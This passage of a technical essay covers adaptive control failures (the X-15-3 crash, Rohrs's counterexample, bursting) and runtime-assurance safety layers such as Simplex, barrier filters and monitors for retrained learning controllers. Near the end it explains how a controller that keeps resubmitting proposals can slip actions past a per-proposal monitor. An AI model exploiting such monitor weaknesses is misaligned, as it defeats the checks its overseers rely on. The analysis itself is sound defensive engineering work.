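The usual solution is to freeze every layer except the last, because the network's output is linear in that layer's weights. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also retrains the hidden layers in a parallel process, then transfers them to the running controller and holds them fixed until the next round. Other recent controllers adapt all layers during operation. As Patil explains, the analysis replaces the network with a linear approximation around its current weights and treats the remainder as a bounded disturbance. As a result, these controllers have weaker guarantees. *LyLA-Therm* (2025), for instance, gives a probabilistic bound on the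 errors but does not prove that they vanish.

Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, divide the work differently. They train a policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to good results, and then leave it unchanged. An adaptive inner loop makes the real plant behave like the simulated one. They prove that the state stays bounded from any starting point and that the tracking error vanishes, and they test the method on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform. The proof needs four assumptions:

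1. Unknown forces act through the same channels as the controls.
2. The trained policy keeps the simulated plant within bounds.
3. The unknown forces are a weighted sum of known functions.
4. Actuators may weaken but not reverse, which is the old condition on the sign of the gain.

The neural network enters the proof only through the second assumption, so the proof would not cover a policy that continued to train. The combined controller is also not necessarily optimal for the changed plant, because it is designed to restore the behaviour of the original.

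Vernade and colleagues tried a similar combination on a simulated running robot. When they halved the friction in its joints, the trained policy's performance dropped drastically, and an adaptive layer restored it. To make this work, they adapted only one kind of coefficient, in steps scaled by 10⁻⁷, and replaced the tracking error with a one-step prediction error. They acknowledge that this last change loses the guarantees of the linear case. They also note that the standard algorithms for training such policies have no comparable guarantees, and that a common update rule can diverge when used with neural networks.

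Developers who retrain a large model while people use it know far less about the plant. Training software calculates how each weight affects the loss on the training data, but not whether a change will make users more or less careful, so the sign of the gain is unknown for that part of the loop. Nobody has a bound on the number of variables that describe a population of users, or knows how many steps separate an update from its effect on them. A news service that holds its click rate steady with increasingly sensational stories may not be minimum phase. Developers also change the data, the objective and the step size between training runs, so the learning rule is not fixed. To include those decisions in the state, an analyst would also need equations for how the developers behave.

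## Why have adaptive controllers failed, and what fixed them?

An adaptive controller changes its gains in response to what it measures, so electrical noise, an actuator at its limit, or a short delay that the designer left out of the model can raise or lower a gain when the plant needs no such change. Engineers first saw this in flight, with a controller that had no stability proof. In the early 1980s they found that controllers with proofs could fail too.

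### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA used to study flight at up to six times the speed of sound and at the edge of space. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the controller gains. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

Tail surfaces that turn an aircraft sharply in dense air do almost nothing at 75 kilometres, so the control loop needs a much higher gain there. The MH-96 raised the gain on each axis until the loop began to oscillate faintly, on the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillations near the frequency at which instability would appear, and a motor lowered the gain when they were stronger than a preset level and raised it when they were weaker. The controller worked without measuring speed or altitude, and its designers didn't need an accurate model of the aerodynamics. NASA's *Experience with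 the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the controller had only two persistent failures that affected performance in 65 flights, and that the aircraft handled better with it than with the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* describes two weaknesses of the method. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain frequencies that pass through the filter and drive the gain too low. A command large enough to saturate the electronics hides the oscillation, and the gain then rises too high. Both problems occurred on 15 November 1967.

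According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Major Michael Adams launched at 10:30:07, and one minute later, at about 27 kilometres, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc. For almost three minutes it sent noise through the aircraft's electrical system, which drove the gains down. Low gains would have mattered little in thick air, but Adams was leaving the atmosphere, where small rocket thrusters had to take over from the tail. The MH-96 armed these thrusters when its average gain rose to the 90% level and disarmed them when it fell to 60%, so they stayed off for most of the coast through the top of the flight.

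Adams saw and reported warning lights for a flight-data computer and its instruments, but no indicator showed him that the thrusters were off. By chance they came back on just before each planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he moved the stick. While rocking the wings as planned, he banked too far, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had cut out, and he switched them on again. Ground control repeatedly told him that his heading was good.

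At 10:33:05 Adams changed to a left-hand stick that directly operated a separate set of thruster controls. His main attitude instrument had two display modes, and he apparently mistook one for the other, so his corrections turned the nose further away from the flight path. The aircraft was flying sideways as it descended through 73 kilometres, and it began to spin. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin.

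The large commands and fast rotation now kept the gain changer from detecting the oscillation, and every gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres, upside down and diving. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but it did not. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing through 20 degrees and back at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams could no longer control either. The aircraft broke up at about 18 kilometres, and he died.

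### Two explanations of the crash

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and then with a modern adaptive controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. With the MH-96, the heading drifted to about 15 degrees, and the simulated aircraft then spun and dived. The modern controller combined gains calculated in advance for ten points along the planned path with an adaptive part that had a stability proof and allowed for the actuators' limits. With this controller, the simulated aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault. Dydek and colleagues conclude that with today's controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

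The simulation does not support such a broad conclusion. The 80% loss is an assumption, whereas Thompson and Welsh describe noise that lowered the gains and disarmed the thrusters. The simulation controls the aircraft with only the engine and aerodynamic surfaces, not the thrusters. It also replaces the pilot with an automatic loop that follows the planned path and cannot misread an instrument. Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that the wing-rocking did not become excessive in their simulation and that the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin. The result is good evidence that a controller designed for a weakened actuator can handle one. In a later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they describe more cautiously how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

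NASA's later review gives more weight to factors outside the controller. Barshi and colleagues first blame managers for not requiring environmental tests of experimental equipment before it flew. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams, although the telemetry had become erratic one minute after launch. They judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it then. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise emphasises how power and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions.

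Barshi and colleagues still blame the MH-96 for the last stage. It was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and the oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They think the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. On two earlier flights, saturation had already left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

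The two explanations mostly concern different stages of the flight. A better adaptive law could plausibly have prevented the final oscillation. It would not have changed the display, the missing thruster indicator or the reassurances from the ground, which did more to bring about the spin. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call this the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014). However, few crewed vehicles have had such controllers. Thompson and Welsh doubted that aircraft needed them, because fixed gains had given the other two X-15s satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6.

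### Rohrs's counterexample

The classical stability proofs assume that the engineer knows the plant's relative degree and a bound on its order. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) objected that no engineer knows these exactly, because every real plant has some fast dynamics that the model omits.

They simulated a controller designed for the plant dy/dt = −y + 2u. In the simulated plant, u did not act directly. It first passed through a fast component with output v:

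v″ + 30v′ + 229v = 229u, and dy/dt = −y + 2v.

The fast component on its own settles about fifteen times as quickly as the part the designer modelled, so an engineer might reasonably ignore it. The reference model was dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, and the controller adjusted two gains, one on the output and one on the command r. The loop was stable with the starting gains.

The 1982 paper reported instability from disturbances of only a few millionths. Two other researchers, Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic, then found errors in the simulations. The corrected version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, needed far larger disturbances but reached the same conclusion:

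| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | slow drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the closed loop delays a signal by half a cycle, so a correction arrives with the wrong sign and reinforces the error, while adaptation keeps raising the gain.

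The slow drift has a different cause and can occur at any frequency. The update rule multiplies the error by another measured signal. If both contain the same sine wave, their product has a non-zero average, because sin² is never negative, and a gain that integrates this product keeps moving in one direction. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a smaller disturbance delays instability but doesn't prevent it. They wrote that unless someone fixed this, existing adaptive algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods.

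### A gain that climbs for 23 minutes

The self-tuning gain described earlier, with dx/dt = x + u, u = −kx and dk/dt = g x², shows the drift in its simplest form. With g = 1 and x(0) = 1, k settled at 2.41. Without delays, a further rise in k would do no harm.

Now let the command pass through two actuator lags of 0.1 seconds each before it reaches the plant. The loop's characteristic equation becomes

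(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0,

or, multiplied out,

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

The standard test for a cubic requires k > 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(k − 1). The loop is therefore stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2.

Suppose that sensor noise or some other persistent error holds the mean of the measured x² at 0.01. The gain then rises by 0.01 per second and covers the distance from 2.41 to 16.2 in

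(16.2 − 2.41)/0.01 ≈ 1,380 seconds,

or about 23 minutes. For most of that time the record looks excellent, with a typical error of 0.1 that does not grow. An engineer who tested the loop for ten minutes would approve it. At half the error the climb takes 92 minutes. Once k passes the limit, the loop oscillates about every 0.7 seconds with growing swings. These increase x², so the gain climbs faster still, and the rule contains nothing that could lower it.

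The gain can keep growing even when the disturbance fades to zero. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs a fading disturbance for which the state x also goes to zero, but so slowly that the integral of x² is infinite. After 5,000 units of time, the state has fallen to about 3% of its initial value, while the gain has reached a magnitude of nearly 190 and is still growing.

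### Was the conclusion too sweeping?

Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. Several replies narrow its scope, including one about the commands. Rohrs and colleagues tested every disturbance with a constant command, which does not provide persistent excitation. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that persistent excitation plays a major role in such failures and presented ways to avoid them. The command that caused instability without a disturbance was concentrated at a frequency where the plant differs greatly from the model. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that limiting the permitted commands could prevent that instability.

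A second reply is to modify the rules. Nguyen notes that two standard modifications can stabilise Rohrs's plant, although designers choose their coefficients ad hoc.

These replies do not refute the narrower claim. A designer can restrict commands but not disturbances, and the original rules do not protect against a persistent disturbance. Kokotovic and colleagues called the instability of slow adaptation a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback with fixed parameters.

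### Bursting

An adaptive loop, such as one with a self-tuning controller, can run quietly for a long time, suddenly oscillate, and then become quiet again. Control engineers call this bursting.

Let the plant be y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t), with a target of 1. The controller estimates the two coefficients as â and b̂ and applies u = (1 − ây)/b̂. At rest y is 1 and u is 0.5, so any estimates with

â + 0.5b̂ = 1

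fit the data perfectly. The true pair (0.5, 1) satisfies this equation, but so does (0.8, 0.4). While the loop rests, noise can move the estimates along this line, and no prediction error pulls them back. The deviation from target, meanwhile, is multiplied at each step by

0.5 − â/b̂.

This factor is zero for the true pair, −1 at (0.75, 0.5), and −1.5 at (0.8, 0.4). At −1.5, a deviation of 0.001 would exceed 1 within 18 steps. The resulting swings in y and u give the estimator the information it lacked. The estimates return to the true pair, the oscillation dies out, and the estimates begin to drift again.

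Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, attributed such bursts to a lack of persistent excitation. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, constructed a bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation algorithms and used it to derive a lower limit on how badly they can perform in the worst case. If the data remain uninformative, better tuning within that class cannot remove the problem.

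In his later review, Anderson makes the more general point that a model identified from a plant is valid only for a limited range of controllers. For the plant with two actuator lags, a model without the lags correctly predicts a stable loop at a gain of 3. It also predicts a stable, faster loop at a gain of 20, but the real loop diverges. An adaptive controller may therefore choose a gain for which its model is wrong, even though the model fits all its data. The risk grows with the size of the change in gain, so updating in small steps, with fresh data after each, is safer than making a single large change.

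### What the repairs cost

Engineers fixed the adaptive rules by making the gain respond less than fully to the error. Nguyen explains that these modifications keep the error and the parameters bounded but no longer guarantee that the error goes to zero. The drawbacks are easy to see in the example with two actuator lags and dk/dt = g x².

**A dead zone** stops adaptation while the error |x| is below a threshold d. A sine wave whose mean square is 0.01 has a peak of 0.14, so d = 0.15 would halt the 23-minute climb. The designer must know how large the disturbance can be, because the drift resumes if the peak grows to 0.2.

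**Leakage**, or sigma modification, makes the gain decay slowly when nothing pushes it up:

dk/dt = g x² − σk.

With g = 1, σ = 0.001 and a mean x² of 0.01, the gain settles near 10, safely below 16.2. If the mean x² doubles, the balance moves to 20, which is unstable. Leakage also does damage when there is no disturbance. Even a correct gain then decays until it can no longer hold the plant at zero, and the state ends at √(σ/g), or about 0.03. (In neural network training, the same term is called weight decay.) A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so that it fades as tracking improves. *An Optimal Control Modification to Model-Reference Adaptive Control for Fast Adaptation*, by Nguyen, Krishnakumar and Boskovic, discusses e-modification alongside sigma modification.

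**Projection** keeps the gain within fixed limits. A cap of 10 would prevent the drift from destabilising this plant, but the safe cap depends on the plant's dynamics, which the controller was supposed to learn. If the plant were dx/dt = 3x + u with the same lags, the upper stability limit on the gain would be 9.8 instead of 16.2, and a gain of 10 would make the loop unstable. The adaptive law in Dydek and colleagues' X-15 simulation also assumes a known bound on its parameters.

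**Normalisation** divides the update by a measure of signal size, for example

dk/dt = g x²/(1 + x²).

Normalisation protects against large shocks. In the loop without lags, starting from x = 20 and k = 0 with g = 1, the original rule raises the gain to 21, which would make the loop with lags unstable. The normalised rule raises it only to 3.6, but it adapts more slowly, so the deviation peaks at 33 instead of 20. Normalisation does almost nothing about slow drift, because the denominator is barely above 1 when x² = 0.01. Designers therefore have to combine it with one of the other repairs.

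One of Nguyen's simulations shows a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. He applied very fast adaptation to an unstable plant that should have settled at 1. With the standard rule, a delay of 0.002 seconds made the loop unstable. With his modification, which adds damping to the update, the loop tolerated delays of up to 0.28 seconds, but it settled at 1.5 when there was no delay. A smaller damping coefficient would reduce both the error and the tolerable delay.

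Nguyen concludes that the modifications largely relieve these problems but do not eliminate them when the nature of the uncertainty is not completely known. Each modification depends on a number that the designer must supply beforehand, such as the size of the disturbance or the largest safe gain, much as a robust design depends on a known range.

### Neural networks in flight

These repairs made engineers willing to fly adaptive controllers again, including some that contain neural networks. In 2006 NASA flight-tested one on a modified F-15 fighter. Its network learned during flight and changed the control signal directly to reduce the tracking error, without first identifying the aircraft's parameters. The US Air Force and Boeing also flight-tested direct adaptive control on guided bombs many times.

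Nguyen and colleagues mention these tests but did not consider the problem solved. Structural damage can change an aircraft's aerodynamics abruptly, so the controller must learn fast enough to keep the aircraft flying. But fast learning produces high-frequency oscillations, which can excite dynamics missing from the model and make the control loop unstable. They cite the X-15 crash as a reason many engineers still have misgivings about adaptive control.

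## How does a fixed safety layer protect a system whose controller keeps changing?

Leakage, projection and the other repairs make an adaptive controller safer by restricting how it may change. Runtime assurance lets the controller change freely and checks its commands instead. A verified safety layer between the controller and the plant forwards any command that would still leave a way to prevent harm and replaces any that would not.

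The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers can verify and a fast one that they can't. They run the fast program first, allow it only to reorder the list, and then check in a single pass that the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, no matter who wrote the fast program, and would be even if a person did the sorting in its place.

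A throttle command has no comparable test of correctness. Sha instead tests whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would produce. If it could, the machine may carry out the command, even though the command's quality is unknown.

### The parts of Simplex

- The advanced controller does the useful work. It may be a neural network, a long program or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it.
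- The fallback controller is simple and verified. It may perform poorly, as long as it keeps the plant safe.
- The monitor predicts the state that the advanced controller's command would produce.
- The switching rule decides which controller's command reaches the plant, and when the advanced controller gets control back.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had flown for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the region where those older laws can stabilise it.

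Simplex suits learning components because engineers first proposed it for systems whose controllers change. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and updating controllers while the machines were running.

### Why retraining leaves the proof intact

Let F(x, u) be the state that follows x when the plant receives command u. Let S be a safe set that the fallback controller never leaves, so that F(x, u_b(x)) is in S whenever x is in S. If the advanced controller asks for u_a, the rule is:

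use u_a if F(x, u_a) is in S; otherwise use u_b(x).

Suppose the machine starts in S. The monitor accepts u_a only if the next state is in S, and otherwise the fallback controller takes over and keeps the machine in S. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine stays in S.

This proof represents the advanced controller only as a series of commands u_a. It holds for every possible series, so it still holds when retraining changes the commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) accordingly states that engineers need not repeat the verification when the advanced controller changes. The stationarity assumption still applies to everything else, including the plant, the sensors and the safety layer.

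A safety layer also prevents the runaway growth in the earlier example of two stable versions that alternate. Suppose version 1 is the fallback and the danger limit is 10 for both deviations. The monitor accepts a step only if version 1 could take over afterwards without either deviation passing 10. The first three steps run as before and bring the state to (9, 2.125). At step 4, version 2 would produce a deviation of 19.06, so the layer runs version 1 instead. It blocks version 2 again at steps 6 and 8, then lets it run at step 10, when the deviations are small enough. A monitor that checked only the next state would have accepted version 2's command at step 8, because it led to (1.34, 5.44), which is within the limit. From there, however, version 1 would have taken a deviation to 11.55.

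Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the advanced controller do not corrupt the safety layer, that the fallback controller runs on time, and that the fallback controller works despite every fault the design allows for. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies the architecture to a controller that keeps learning in the real plant. The paper's safety guarantee holds at every stage of learning, whether or not the learning succeeds, and the fallback controller also corrects the learner's unsafe actions.

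However, the proof does not cover performance. If an update makes the advanced controller much worse, the fallback controller may run most of the time, leaving the machine safe but useless. Hobbs and colleagues therefore do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the advanced controller.

### Braking in front of a wall

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and its brakes reliably slow it by 5 metres per second squared. It needs

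v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop, so the safety layer must act while at least 40 metres remain. In practice it must act earlier. If half a second can pass between the last check and full braking, a car at constant speed covers another 10 metres, which raises the threshold to 50.

Even 50 metres may be too short, because the advanced controller might be accelerating during that half-second. If the engine can add at most 3 metres per second squared, the car covers 10.4 metres, reaches 21.5 metres per second and then needs 46.2 metres to stop, so the threshold is 56.6 metres. This calculation depends on the engine's limit and not on the advanced controller, so it holds for every checkpoint. The layer never triggers for a version that brakes gently from 100 metres, and it always stops the car before the wall for a version that never brakes for walls.

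The threshold also limits what the car can gain from learning. A new checkpoint might have learned to steer safely around obstacles at 30 metres, but the layer would still stop the car, because the layer's fallback controller can only brake.

Fighter aircraft have used such a layer since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. On the F-16, the advanced controller is the pilot, and the fallback is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) credits Auto GCAS with saving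 13 lives and 12 aircraft.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment to pull up.

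### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex layer either accepts a command or discards it. A safety filter can also adjust it. Suppose the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and h(x) ≥ 0 defines the safe set as before. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, at least one available command u satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is the barrier condition of Ames and colleagues in symbols. The left side is dh/dt, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At each moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

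minimise |u − u_a|² over the available commands that satisfy the inequality.

If u_a satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the nearest command that does. The inequality is linear in u, so standard software can find that command quickly.

For the car, let d be the distance to the wall and u the acceleration, between −5 and 3. Ignoring reaction time, h = d − v²/10 and dh/dt = −v(1 + u/5). With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

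u ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall (m) | 72 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | 3 | 0 | −2.5 | −3.75 | −5 |

At 50 metres, the filter would replace a requested acceleration of 1 with −2.5 but leave a request for −3 unchanged. Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, so at least one command is always permitted there. The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 4h, it would permit full throttle at 48 metres and still require full braking at 40.

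A Simplex switch without reaction time would permit any command until about 40 metres and then apply the full brakes. If the advanced controller keeps commanding throttle, a simple switch can alternate rapidly between throttle and brakes, which wears out the actuators and jolts the passengers. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the fallback controller in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

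Hobbs and colleagues simulated two switches and two filters on a vehicle that tried to accelerate into an obstacle. All four let the vehicle operate in a similar region, but the filters intervened more gradually and were slightly more cautious. Filters also require more computation and the derivatives of the plant's equations. One kind of filter needs no fallback controller, but its designers must find a suitable h, which is hard for complex plants. The alternative is to simulate the fallback controller from the current state during operation and check that it brings the system to a small set of states known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft in a holding circle.

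### A fallback that nobody has verified

Verifying a fallback controller can be almost as hard as verifying the advanced one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking individual plans instead of the controller that produced them. Each step works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
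2. The unverified fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition that the machine can maintain safely forever.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and sends its first command to the plant.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the plant receives the next command from the plan already in storage.

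A plan might have the car follow the advanced controller's commands for half a second, then brake to a stop. If a bug makes the fallback controller leave out the braking, the monitor rejects the plan. The car then follows the previous plan, which still ends in a stop.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller proposes, provided the monitor is correct and the first stored plan is safe. The monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. Developers could therefore retrain both controllers without affecting the proof.

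A monitor that rejected every plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about when the monitor does not interfere. The advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

Tests of the design used simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle. The advanced controller sent every aircraft straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. The fallback controller used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks handle one pair of aircraft at a time, and nobody had proved that they prevent collisions in groups. The monitor required 1,500 feet of separation, and the first stored plan had all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

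| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the smaller separation under Black-Box Simplex is an advantage. The networks alone sent the aircraft far off course to keep them more than 5,000 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex changed their paths only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required.

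The result for 15 aircraft is less reassuring for real flight, because a margin of half a foot leaves almost no room for model errors. Computing time could also be a problem. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so if it had to simulate 15 in turn, it could check only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. For seven robots with much simpler dynamics, Mehmood and colleagues also calculated every position that sensor errors or disturbances could produce, which took about two milliseconds.

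### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, first published in 2017. It describes how to keep an unmanned aircraft within safe bounds when it contains functions too complex to verify by the usual methods. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the hope that, if the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts monitors built to the standard, manufacturers could keep changing the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified.

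Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated this approach on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Separate monitors estimated the same distance using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector used whichever estimate was most reliable at the time. The safety layer then predicted where the aircraft would stop if it braked, and commanded normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

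The team imitated a bad checkpoint by training the network poorly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it taxiing at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These were example runs, so they show that the layer can catch a badly trained network but not how often it would miss one. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallback controllers that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because satellite navigation can measure the same quantity without learning.

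### What protection costs

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured how much a safety layer slows a self-driving car. They started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which detects obstacles with a conventional laser-scanning algorithm and brakes if the learned driving system has missed one. Geometry guarantees that the algorithm finds any obstacle above a minimum height, which depends on the obstacle's distance. But the layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it also brakes for harmless objects beside the car's path.

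Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the learned system's estimate of the lanes. The layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond that lane. In a driving simulator, Bansal and colleagues replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car drove as if the learned system had not detected a parked obstacle. They ran each combination of test conditions ten times.

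| | Own lane: runs with a collision | Next lane: routes completed | Next lane: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Both safety layers prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car failed to complete nine of the ten routes with Perception Simplex, and lane information reduced the number of failures to three. Completed routes took about 45% longer than with the unprotected car, partly because that car drove faster than the speed at which the layer can guarantee a stop. The figure for Perception Simplex comes from a single completed run.

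No protected car finished its route when the obstacle was in its own lane, because each run ended once the car had stopped. Bansal and colleagues tested a remedy in another simulator. There the safety layer sent the obstacle's location to the driving software so that the software could plan a way around it before emergency braking became necessary. The car completed 29 of 39 routes.

The safety guarantee holds only if obstacles are stationary and the sensors and brakes work. If the safety layer uses lane information, the guarantee also depends on a learned component. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new assumption, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. They also show that the risk rises if lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault has a 0.2 probability of making the driving unsafe and a 0.5 probability of misleading the safety layer. Suppose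 also that a missed obstacle has a 0.9 probability of making the driving unsafe if the layer does not catch it. When both faults occur, the probability of unsafe driving is 0.2 with Perception Simplex, 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex and 0.92 with no safety layer.

Such a joint failure is plausible after retraining because the same model produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections, so one faulty update could damage both. Developers who use lane information in this way would therefore have to recheck lane detection after every update, whereas the original Simplex proof did not require rechecking the advanced controller.

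## What must the safety layer get right, and can it learn too?

The Simplex proof still holds after the advanced controller is retrained, but it assumes that the monitor's check is never wrong and that the plant behaves as the monitor's model predicts. Real monitors work from noisy sensors, and many planners keep proposing actions until the monitor accepts one.

### Why checking proposals one at a time fails

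Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask when a safety guarantee really is independent of the advanced controller, which they call the generator. Suppose that a monitor tests each proposed action separately and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. If the controller submits k bad actions and the tests err independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

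1 − (1 − 0.05)^k,

which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. This doesn't require an attack on the monitor. A controller that runs the first action to pass will, by doing so, pick out the monitor's mistakes.

How much risk retrying adds depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If a monitor with a 5% error rate per proposal errs on all the proposals together or on none, retrying adds no risk. If its errors never coincide, the chance of at least one error rises to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. An engineer therefore can't tell from the per-proposal error rate alone how often a bad action will reach the plant.

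### Certifying the whole permitted set

The fix is for the monitor to compute a set of permitted actions without relying on the controller's proposals. An action is viable if it keeps the plant safe and leaves the fallback controller able to take over. The monitor fails if its permitted set contains even one action that is not viable in the plant's true state, and designers must limit the probability of this failure.

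Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible advanced controller, the probability of executing a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the permitted set contains one. It can't be higher, because the plant only executes proposals from the set. It can't be lower either, because a controller that knew the true state could choose the bad action whenever the set contained one. Certifying the set is thus both necessary and sufficient for a limit on bad proposals that holds for every controller. (Wan and colleagues do not call it necessary for safety itself, since an action without a certificate may turn out to be harmless.)

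The car from the previous section is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its distance reading of 50 metres may be wrong by up to 5 metres. The barrier filter allowed an acceleration of at most −2.5 metres per second squared at 50 metres and −3.75 at 45. The monitor should permit only accelerations that are safe at every distance within that error, which are those between −5 and −3.75. If the reading is within 5 metres of the truth with 99% probability, the permitted set contains an unsafe acceleration with at most 1% probability, however many accelerations the controller proposes.

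Over a whole run, the probability of harm is at most

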